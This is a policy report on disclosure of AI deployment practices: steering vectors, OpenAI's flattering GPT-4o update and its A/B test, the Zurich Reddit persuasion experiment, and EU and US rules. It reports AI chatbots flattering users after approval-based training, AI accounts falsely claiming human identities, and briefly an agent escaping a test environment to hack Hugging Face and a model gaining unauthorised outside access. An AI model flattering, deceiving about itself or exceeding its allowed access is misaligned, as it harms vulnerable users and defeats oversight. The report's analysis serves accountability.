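### Steering that improves the answers

A company could use the same techniques to make a model less likely to flatter users, calmer with a distressed user or less likely to invent facts. If the steering vector were always on, a notice on every answer would be pointless because users would soon stop reading it. Always-on steering resembles a new version of the model, and the company can disclose it the same way, with a new version label and a change log entry.

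Researchers would still need to know about well-meant steering, because it can have side effects. In Anthropic's own tests, steering Mythos 5 against awareness of being graded also changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. A psychologist studying how a chatbot comforts people could mistake the effect of a new steering vector for a property of the model if they weren't told about it.

Companies should not be able to skip event notices whenever they consider the steering an improvement, since Anthropic presumably thought that its hidden limits made Fable 5 better for the world. A more practical test is whether the system gives users less than they asked for while appearing to give them all of it. Under this test, making a model less flattering would normally not require a notice, but weakening the code it writes for an engineer or steering a chatbot away from criticism of its owner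 would.

Some cases will be less clear, such as a steering vector that makes a model more cautious about medical questions. The user may get a safer answer, or she may miss a detail her doctor would have wanted her to know. A short notice that the company has applied extra caution would take little effort and let her ask for more detail.

Neither kind of user needs the steering vector, and publishing it would help only someone who already had the weights. Auditors should see a list of every intervention that can act on the live system, along with what triggers each one and the results of tests for what else it changes. They could then also check whether a company that says it has stopped steering in secret has done so.

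## Experiments on users: the ChatGPT update that flattered people

Companies often test a new model, prompt or steering vector on a small share of their users before releasing it to everyone. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. People in the test liked the new version, so OpenAI released it. Three days later the company began withdrawing the update because it had made ChatGPT excessively flattering.

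### How the update got through

OpenAI's engineers had built many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful using intelligence and safety tests. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one version, known internally as HH, did best when OpenAI tested the finalists on users. According to four employees, people preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return daily.

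The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and said it felt off because it praised users extravagantly and was too eager to keep the conversation going. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms that some expert testers found the model's behaviour "slightly off" and the company launched it anyway because of positive signals from users. OpenAI says its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI had a clearer warning than its account suggests.

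OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, and users complained immediately. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

OpenAI initially said that several changes had combined badly. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The live test also relied partly on the same kind of rating, so it was unlikely to reveal that the model had learned to please people too much.

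The rollback didn't fully solve the problem either. OpenAI described the restored version, from late March, as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too. Sam Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this fault.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did | What it told users |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Tried candidate versions on a small number of users | Neither of its later accounts mentions a notice to them |
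| 24–25 April | Gave HH to everyone | Altman posted that the update improved "both intelligence and personality"; the release notes gave too little detail, as OpenAI later admitted |
| 29 April | Published its first account | It had relied too much on short-term feedback and had restored an earlier version |
| 2 May | Published its second account | It had run a live test, and some testers had had doubts |

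The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentions neither the live test nor the testers' doubts. In the second, OpenAI promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models, even "subtle" ones, and to explain their known limitations. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch even if test results looked good, and that it would sometimes let volunteers test models early.

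OpenAI's promise to announce changes covers updates but not tests, so the company could keep it and still give 1% of users an unannounced version for a month. Five months after making the promise, OpenAI ran what it called a test of a new safety router, and ChatGPT users had to work out for themselves how widely it was switching their models.

### How a successful test can hide harm

In an A/B test, software assigns each user at random to version A or version B. If the groups are large, they will be alike on average in age, mood and everything else, so a clear difference in results probably comes from the version. The company chooses a metric, such as the share of users who approve of the answers, and compares the groups:

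effect = p(B) − p(A)

Here p(A) and p(B) are the shares who approve of each version. With n users in each group, the margin of error is about

1.96 × √[(p(A) × (1 − p(A)) + p(B) × (1 − p(B))) ÷ n]

If the effect is larger than this margin, chance is an unlikely explanation.

The metric can improve while a few users are harmed. In the invented example below, each version goes to 10,000 users, 200 of whom are prone to delusions. Version B flatters everyone and encourages some of the 200 to act on false beliefs.

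| Users | Approve of A | Approve of B | Seriously harmed by A | Seriously harmed by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,800 others | 6,860 (70%) | 7,154 (73%) | 0 | 0 |
| 200 prone to delusions | 140 (70%) | 180 (90%) | 2 | 10 |
| All 10,000 | 7,000 (70%) | 7,334 (73.3%) | 2 | 10 |

Approval rises by 3.3 points, with a margin of error of about 1.2, so B looks like a clear success. Serious harm rises fivefold, but the company isn't measuring it. The people at risk also raise the approval score, because they enjoy the agreement that is hurting them. Among the 500 million people who used ChatGPT weekly at the time, eight extra cases per 10,000 would mean 400,000 more people harmed.

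Chatbots seem to harm some users more than others. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* reports that people more prone to attachment were more likely to experience negative effects, although the study could not show that the chatbot caused them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. HH was live for only a few days, so it can't explain most of those cases.

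A company can look for harm directly, but a small live test may include too few vulnerable people to show it. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. A test group of 10,000 would include about seven such users, too few to detect anything but an enormous change. A company therefore also needs tests that try to provoke the problem in simulated conversations. OpenAI had no such test for sycophancy in its launch process, though Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

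### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On 26 April 2025, the day after OpenAI finished rolling out the ChatGPT update, the moderators of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView told members that researchers from the University of Zurich had been experimenting on them. People on the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind.

The team's draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how AI-run accounts commented on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. The software assigned each post at random to one of three conditions:

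- **Generic.** The models saw only the post.
- **Personalised.** Another model first read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The models then used those guesses in their replies.
- **Community aligned.** A model trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote the replies.

For each post, the software generated 16 replies and had a model pick the best one in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content. Personalised comments earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community-aligned ones 9%, compared with 3% for human comments. These figures cover only 478 posts, because the team discarded those that were later deleted. The gap between personalised and generic comments was well within the margin of error, so profiling people, the most intrusive part of the experiment, had no clear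 effect.

Many of the comments also made false claims about who was writing. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among the personas. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit had allowed the moderators to release. In 43% of them, the AI claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or an experience it could not have had. The Decoder counted 1,783 comments in the full experiment.

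The draft says the university's ethics committee approved the study, but the committee had expressed serious reservations. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the committee called the project "exceptionally challenging" in April 2024. It recommended telling participants as much as possible and following Reddit's rules, which the researchers did not do. The forum banned AI-generated comments. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* adds that the committee had approved arguments based on values, and that the team switched to personal profiling without seeking approval. The university said the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that the researchers were responsible.

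The researchers told the moderators about the study in March 2025, after it ended. They argued at first that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, then apologised. The principal investigator received a formal warning, and Reddit banned the accounts. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university said the results would not be published. The ethics committee promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

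The committee failed to protect the forum's members, but its involvement gave the moderators somewhere to complain and left a record of its advice. The ChatGPT users in OpenAI's test had neither. OpenAI's list of pre-launch checks includes safety tests and expert testers, but no ethics committee.

The Zurich team's deception was more serious, since ChatGPT's users knew they were talking to a machine. But OpenAI's decision affected far more people, and its test directly shaped a product that some of them relied on for personal advice.

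### Why product tests usually avoid ethics review

A much larger experiment had raised the same issue a decade earlier. In 2014, Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics published a study of emotional contagion, the spread of moods from one person to another. For a week in 2012, Facebook had hidden some positive or negative posts from the news feeds of 689,003 people. Those who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. Even the largest effect was tiny, at 0.02 standard deviations. Facebook later admitted that it had gone about the study the wrong way.

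Cornell University, where one of the academics worked, had decided that its ethics board did not need to review the experiment, because Facebook had run it for its own purposes. The Common Rule, the main American rule on research ethics, applies to human research that the federal government conducts or funds, and it defines research as work designed to contribute to general knowledge. A company that spends its own money to test which version of its chatbot people prefer usually falls outside the rule on both counts.

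Facebook drew criticism because it published its results in a scientific journal. Companies that run similar tests without disclosing them attract much less attention, which creates a bad incentive to keep such tests quiet.

### Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates some tests based on the AI system's purpose, regardless of who pays for them. It generally exempts research and development done before a product's launch, but a clause set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) treats testing in real-world conditions separately.

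The EU AI Act's *Article 60* sets the conditions for testing high-risk systems on real people before launch, outside the supervised schemes known as regulatory sandboxes. High-risk systems include those for hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* extended the article to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices and toys. It also let national governments set up similar schemes for another group of products that includes cars.

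Under Article 60, the company must submit a plan to the national regulator and get its approval. If the regulator doesn't reply within 30 days, the company can treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires explicit approval. The company must also register the test, which can last up to six months and be extended for up to six more. Any ethics review that other laws require still applies.

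Article 61 requires the company to get each participant's informed consent before the test. The company must explain the test's purpose, conditions and expected length, and tell people that they can refuse or leave at any time without giving a reason. It must also tell them how to ask for the system's decision to be reversed or disregarded. Law enforcement can test without consent when asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must not harm the people involved.

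Both articles have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date according to ComplexDiscovery's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking* (2026). The July amendments did not postpone these articles, but they postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. They also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so until then companies may be able to dispute which tests need approval.

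Neither article would have covered OpenAI's test. ChatGPT was already on the market, and a general chatbot doesn't count as high-risk just because people ask it for personal advice. Under these articles, a company needs the regulator's approval and each applicant's consent to try out a new hiring tool on real applicants, but it needs neither to make its existing chatbot more flattering for a million users.

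### When to ask for consent

Asking people before every test would be excessive. A large company may run many tests at once, some on details as minor as the colour of a button, and users would soon agree without reading. Volunteers also differ from other users. OpenAI's early testing phase will probably attract enthusiasts, who may not react to a new model as an anxious or lonely person would.

Consent makes more sense when a test involves deception, political persuasion or people's mental health, or when the company has reason to think one version could hurt someone. The April update would have met that standard once testers warned it validated people too much.

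People can agree to take part in a study without knowing exactly what it will test. This addresses the usual objection that people behave differently when they know about a test. The Zurich researchers, for example, said revealing the AI would have made their study unfeasible.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people who used a custom-built chatbot. They knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Over eight weeks, these participants' views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for another group after a single openly persuasive conversation.

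The experiment shows that researchers can measure even a small covert effect on people who know they are in a study. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that this knowledge may have made the participants warier and the effect smaller. But a company running an A/B test mainly wants to compare two versions. If both groups receive the same notice, its effects on their behaviour largely cancel out, unless it changes how people react to one version more than the other. That could happen with flattery, since people who know about a test may be more suspicious of lavish praise.

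Covert tests can also lose a company some goodwill. In the same experiment, people whose chatbot had been covertly arguing with them were slightly more likely to think it was biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

### Notices, results and a register

For routine tests, a standing notice with an opt-out would be enough. In it, the company could state that it compares versions of its models, list what it may vary, such as tone, length or safety rules, and link to a switch that keeps the user on the standard version. Few people would think about the notice while chatting, so it would hardly affect their behaviour. The switch would also let researchers and downstream developers stay on one fixed version.

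After the test, when disclosure can no longer affect the result, the company could also tell users whether they were in it. A line in the user's account might read, "From 10 to 20 April, you used a test version with a different conversational style." Someone who had asked ChatGPT about leaving a job during that period could then ask again.

Companies also worry that notices would reveal unreleased features to competitors. This concern is reasonable for a new product, and a company could describe such a test only in general terms until launch. The concern is weaker for a change in tone, because every user in the test can already see the new behaviour and post screenshots, and rivals can open accounts too. If the company abandons a feature, it could publish a short description after a fixed delay, perhaps six months.

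Publishing results later helps researchers and the public learn from a test without affecting the people in it. OpenAI's second account, for example, let other developers see how approval ratings had misled the company. But publication comes too late for anyone the test has harmed, and a company that chooses which results to publish can leave out the embarrassing ones. Developers on LMArena could similarly test many private variants and publish only the best score.

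A confidential register would make that harder. Before a test begins, the company would record what it is changing, how many people will be involved, which metrics it will use and what would make it stop the test. A regulator could later compare the published results with the original entry. The EU already has something like this for tests under Article 60, where only the authorities can see the registered details unless the company agrees to publish them. To keep the number of entries manageable, the requirement to register could cover only tests that change how a model handles personal advice, politics or safety.

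A register entry for the April test would have shown that OpenAI was measuring approval and use but not sycophancy. A regulator might well have missed why that mattered, as OpenAI did. The entry would be more useful if the company also had to record its own testers' objections and explain in writing why it was overruling them. Users wouldn't need to see that explanation during the test, but an investigator would want it if the launch went wrong.

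## The European Union's rules: one set of documents, several readers

A European regulator investigating a launch like that of the flattering ChatGPT update could request many documents, though it would find no register of live experiments on ordinary chatbots. Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies to document their general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Different readers are entitled to different parts of that documentation.

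The basic duties are in Article 53. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a company must prepare:

- technical documentation of the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, for the AI Office (the Commission's supervisor for these models) and national authorities
- information for downstream developers about what the model can and can't do
- a policy for complying with copyright law
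- a public summary of the content used for training.

Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents of the documentation for authorities, and Annex XII does the same for downstream developers. Article 53 requires a company to publish only one of these documents, the training summary, which contains nothing about how a chatbot runs. A company that releases a model openly, with its weights, can skip the documentation for authorities and developers unless the model is among the most advanced.

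The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, fills in the details. Independent experts drafted it in a process that involved close to 1,000 stakeholders, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove their compliance in other ways.

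### Who can read each line of the form

The transparency chapter comes with a *Model Documentation Form*. Crosses beside each entry show whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream developers. Downstream developers should get their entries without asking. The AI Office and national authorities have to request theirs, and national authorities must do so through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and can cover only what the authority strictly needs.

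| Entry | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name and public versions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence that the model is authentic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Models it was built from | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | As a range | As a range |
| Computing power used in training | To two significant figures | To the nearest power of ten | No |
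| Reasons for key training choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical means of building the model into a product | No | No | Yes |

The AI Office could get the exact number of parameters (weights) in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is 2.8 trillion, while developers would see only the range "more than 1 trillion". Moonshot has published the number anyway, but for a closed model, the range keeps the exact size from customers who are also competitors.

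The entry on base models would have been useful for Composer 2. If Cursor counts as the provider of a general-purpose model, it has to list Kimi K2.5 there, and any company building a product on Composer should receive the name automatically. But a bank whose programmers only use Composer isn't building an AI system on it, so the bank has no right to the form.

The entry on authenticity seems to be meant for the wrong readers. The evidence can be a hash, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the model's files, or the web address of the official service. Developers who buy through resellers are most at risk of getting a substitute, yet the box for sharing this evidence with them isn't ticked. A hash would let a developer check a downloaded copy in minutes, though a web address wouldn't prove which weights the service runs.

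The form has no column for the public. It also has no entry for system prompts, filters, routers or live experiments, so most facts about deployment can appear in the EU's documents only through the Code's safety chapter.

### The Model Report

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to writing a Model Report on each model with systemic risk before releasing it. These are the most advanced models, whose failures or misuse could do harm on a large scale. Training a model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is enough to put it in this group.

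The company must give the AI Office this report by the release date, even if the office hasn't requested it. The report can't be redacted unless national security law requires it. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days late.

In the report, the company must provide the system prompt and explain the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and which topics it should refuse. It must also describe every safety measure and its limitations, the versions of the model on the market, and how their safeguards differ. For each relevant test, it must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs so that officials can judge the results themselves.

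The Code refers to "the system prompt", although one model can have many. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) argues that a company must hand over the prompts for all its own products that use the model. Chan points out that the chat version of Grok 4 had an instruction about handling political questions neutrally that the API version lacked, so an official who saw only one prompt could misjudge the risk of manipulation. Chan works at GovAI, a research non-profit, so his reading is not official, but it fits the purpose of the report. He doesn't think the duty covers downstream developers' prompts, so a furniture shop could keep the lowest price in its prompt private.

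For Grok, the report could partly make up for the loss of public disclosure. xAI has stopped updating its public repository, but it signed the safety chapter, so it should still be giving the AI Office its prompts for any model with systemic risk. Chan suggests that officials compare the submitted prompts with leaked ones and ask how the company prevents unauthorised edits. He acknowledges that leaked copies can be wrong. Describing a review process to officials also would not have stopped the employee who bypassed xAI's.

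For most models in this group, the company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version, its written reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The company normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

The public gets much less. A company must publish a summary of the Model Report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must give high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and safeguards, but the company can remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Code doesn't require the summary to include the system prompt. Anthropic's 319-page system card for Fable 5 went well beyond this minimum.

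### Which of the seven facts the rules reach

The rules don't require a company to publish its **weights** or give them to developers. The company must explain in its Model Report whom it is protecting them from and how. The AI Office can demand access to a model to evaluate it, which suits its needs better than a permanent copy. A company doesn't have to follow the Code's security measures for a model less capable than one already free to download, presumably because a thief would gain little.

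These rules cover **model identity** better than any other fact. Developers get names and versions, and the AI Office should learn how the safeguards on Fable 5 differ from those on Mythos 5, although the two models share weights. Users have no right to know which model answered them, and even more general questions can go unanswered. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission declined in September to say which model versions were available in the EU.

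Companies give the AI Office **system prompts** in the Model Report, but only for models with systemic risk. The report also covers **classifiers**, since the Code lists input and output filtering among its examples of safety measures. The Code does not specifically require companies to report how often a filter blocks harmless requests, though an official could count these false alarms as a limitation of the filter. A filter against distillation may fall outside the report to the extent that it protects the company's business.

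Whether **routing** belongs in the Model Report depends on the router's purpose. A router that sends suspected hackers to a weaker model belongs there because it is a safety measure, but one that chooses between a fast and a slow model probably doesn't. The AI Office could still ask about the second kind, because signatories must keep a detailed description of how their software components feed into one another. OpenAI's distress router is harder to classify because public mental health isn't one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, which are biological and similar weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It appears only among the examples of other risks to consider.

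The Code doesn't mention **steering interventions** by name, but its examples of safety measures include training a model to give "unhelpful responses", which is close to what Anthropic did to Fable 5's answers about AI research. Anthropic would probably have had to describe the hidden limits to the AI Office, because the Code treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. The company could then have left that description out of the public summary on the grounds that publicity would weaken the limits.

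**Live experiments** are the largest gap. The Act requires consent for some real-world tests of high-risk systems, but the Code has no equivalent for comparing versions of a chatbot. The AI Office might still hear about a test that seriously harmed someone's mental health, because a company that learns its model was involved in such harm has 15 days to file an initial incident report.

Since 2 August 2026, a separate part of the Act has required chatbots to tell people that they are talking to an AI, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The woman with the network question is therefore entitled to know that an AI answered her, but not that Opus 4.8 did so in place of Fable 5.

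### Reports every six months, changes every week

The Code limits its safety chapter to models, "not AI systems", but asks companies to take the surrounding system into account when they assess risk. The documents are still organized around the model's life cycle.

A company must update its Model Report when it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. If the reason is a deliberate change to the model, the company must update the report before it puts the changed model on the market. It must also send an updated report at least every six months for each of its most capable models, unless the model hasn't changed in relevant ways or a more capable one is due within a month.

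That schedule suits a new model, but a company that adjusts its router every week could make about 26 changes between reports. Each might be too small to trigger an update, even if together they send many more people to a different model. OpenAI would probably not have updated a report for the version of GPT-4o that flattered users either, since it thought the test results were good.

The deadlines are also too long for short-lived changes. A company has five business days after approving an updated report to give it to the AI Office. Grok's "white genocide" instruction lasted several hours, and the outdated code that xAI blamed for the July posts ran for 16 hours, so both would have been gone before a report arrived.

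Routing causes a further problem because it involves several models. The Code allows one report to cover them all if the risks of one can't be understood without the others. Officials could learn from such a report which routes exist, but they would need the company's logs to learn how often it used each one.

If companies had to file a new report after every edit, a small regulator would receive more reports than it could read. A dated log of changes to prompts, routes and test versions would take less work, and officials could request the entries for the relevant week after a complaint. The Code requires a changelog for the Model Report but not for the live system.

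### Confidentiality under Article 78

Companies can give the authorities more than they would publish because Article 78 restricts what the authorities can do with the information. The European Commission (2025) notes in the Code's transparency chapter that officials must protect trade secrets, including source code, and other confidential business information. Officials also need adequate cybersecurity, since an office holding unredacted reports from many leading developers would be an attractive target for spies.

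Downstream developers get narrower access, and a company can protect its intellectual property when deciding what to give them. That is a fair reason to withhold training methods, which a competitor could copy, but a weaker reason to withhold a change to a filter that affects the developer's product, because the developer will see the effects anyway.

Confidentiality also applies when the AI Office investigates a company. Under draft procedural rules, companies could see the case file only through outside advisers, which would help keep rivals' secrets from them (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). But confidentiality also means the public must rely on officials to notice problems and act on them. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before its new powers began.

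### Who signed, and what has happened since

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Others in industry called on the EU to "stop the clock". DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list.

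A company that refuses to sign the Code still has the same legal duties. Chan quotes guidance in which the Commission expects companies that haven't signed to explain how they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with those in the Code. So Meta avoids the Code's commitments but may still have to justify each difference between its own measures and the Code's.

The EU's amendments of July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, but the Commission's updated text shows no changes to Article 53. Enforcement began on schedule on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.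 GPT-5 came out five days after the duties began, so it does not get the extra time.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. He found these "simple" requests more complicated than the label suggests. The office has also opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and downstream developers.

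Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the safety questions covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring of use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Article 53 requires developers to make only one document public, a summary of their training data, and many had published a sketchy one or none at all. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and failing to answer that one can lead to a fine.

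Two incidents over the summer have made disclosure more urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. In September a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases.

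Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that the companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. By late November the Commission was still asking questions and had announced no fine. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

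Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because they happened during testing and the Act exempts research before a product's launch. The Commission can point out that signatories accepted a Code that covers a model's whole life, including development before release, but a voluntary code can't extend the law.

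## United States rules: federal purchasing and California's frontier AI law

The European Union gets documents about AI models by regulating the companies that make them. The US government gets some of its documents as a customer, because an agency can refuse to buy a chatbot until the vendor explains how it works. California requires the largest developers to publish documents about their models' most serious risks, whether or not the state buys anything from them.

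### The federal order on neutral AI

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to put accuracy first and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers.

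The neutrality principle allows a developer to build in a partisan or ideological judgement if the user asks for it or if it is "readily accessible to the end user". Disclosure can therefore make an otherwise forbidden instruction acceptable. In February 2025, xAI instructed Grok to ignore sources that criticised Musk and Trump. If an agency had bought Grok then, hiding that instruction would probably have broken the rule. xAI could have argued that it complied because users could get Grok to show its prompt. The order doesn't specify how easy the access has to be.

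The order lets vendors meet its transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents. It also directs the budget office to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose model weights. This is sensible for checking political bias, because an agency can read a prompt and review test results, but few agencies could find bias by examining billions of weights.

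### What agencies can ask for under M-26-04

The budget office turned the order into instructions on 11 December 2025, in memo M-26-04. The memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), sets out two levels of disclosure. For every language model it buys, an agency must request at least an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased answers.

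An agency can ask for more if its planned use calls for it, and Vought suggests that chatbots serving the public may need the extra documents. The fuller list includes:

- system prompts, particularly instructions on how to answer when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory
- the types of output that the vendor's filters restrict
- the results of bias tests and the methods behind them
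- changes the vendor made to comply with another country's rules
- prompts, classifiers, fine-tuning and filters that a reseller has added to another company's model.

Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs buys a chatbot for its benefits website from a reseller that has added its own prompt and abusive-message filter to another company's model. The department could receive all the minimum documents without learning about either addition. With the fuller list, it could ask for both, and might discover that the filter blocks veterans who swear while describing an injury.

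The department might still struggle to get the original developer's prompt. Vought acknowledges that when an agency buys through a middleman, the information it can get depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate. The memo also doesn't require the department to show veterans anything it receives, even though the order makes end-user access part of the test of neutrality.

Requests under the fuller list should concern the two principles. Because accuracy is one of them, an agency could reasonably ask about a router that sends difficult questions to a less accurate model, though the memo doesn't mention routers or live experiments. For changes after purchase, the memo only advises agencies to consider asking for new disclosures when a vendor adds features or components. A vendor might not count an edited prompt as a new feature or component, so an agency that wants notice of prompt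 edits should require it in the contract.

Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies have to amend those contracts only "to the extent practicable", before using any option to extend them. Self-evaluation is harder to fix with paperwork, because a vendor can choose bias tests that its model passes. An agency could test the finished chatbot, including the reseller's additions, with its own questions before it pays.

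Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* lists this deadline as in force. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise. It doesn't cover national security systems, though Vought encourages their operators to follow it where they can.

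### California's law, step by step

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for its strictest duties. Most of the law's duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

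California's law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what protections it will apply, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it secures unreleased weights. The developer chooses its own rules but must follow them. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

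A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card containing this information meets the requirement.

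The company may remove passages when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This resembles the AI Futures Project's proposal for redacting dangerous parts of a system prompt, but California doesn't require an outsider to confirm that the hidden part matches the description. The EU's AI Office gets a full report at release, while an investigator in California would have to seek the missing text later.

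Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The public can also report incidents. Large developers must send the office summaries of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The public can't obtain developers' incident reports or these summaries through a records request. From January 2027, the office will publish an anonymized summary of incidents each year.

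Lawmakers originally planned to make the internal risk assessments public. Late amendments made them confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

### Which deployment facts the American rules reach

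SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes most of the problems that ordinary users have with deployed AI systems. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed in one of a few specified ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without supervision, or escaping its developer's control. A chatbot that encourages delusions in thousands of separate conversations could do great harm without meeting this definition.

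| Deployment fact | Federal agencies under M-26-04 | The public under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Should avoid asking for them | Can read how the company protects unreleased weights |
| Model identity | Receive a model, system or data card | Get a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model |
| System prompt | May request it | Have no right to it |
| Classifiers | May request the types of output restricted and a reseller's additions | Get a summary if the filter is a step under the safety framework |
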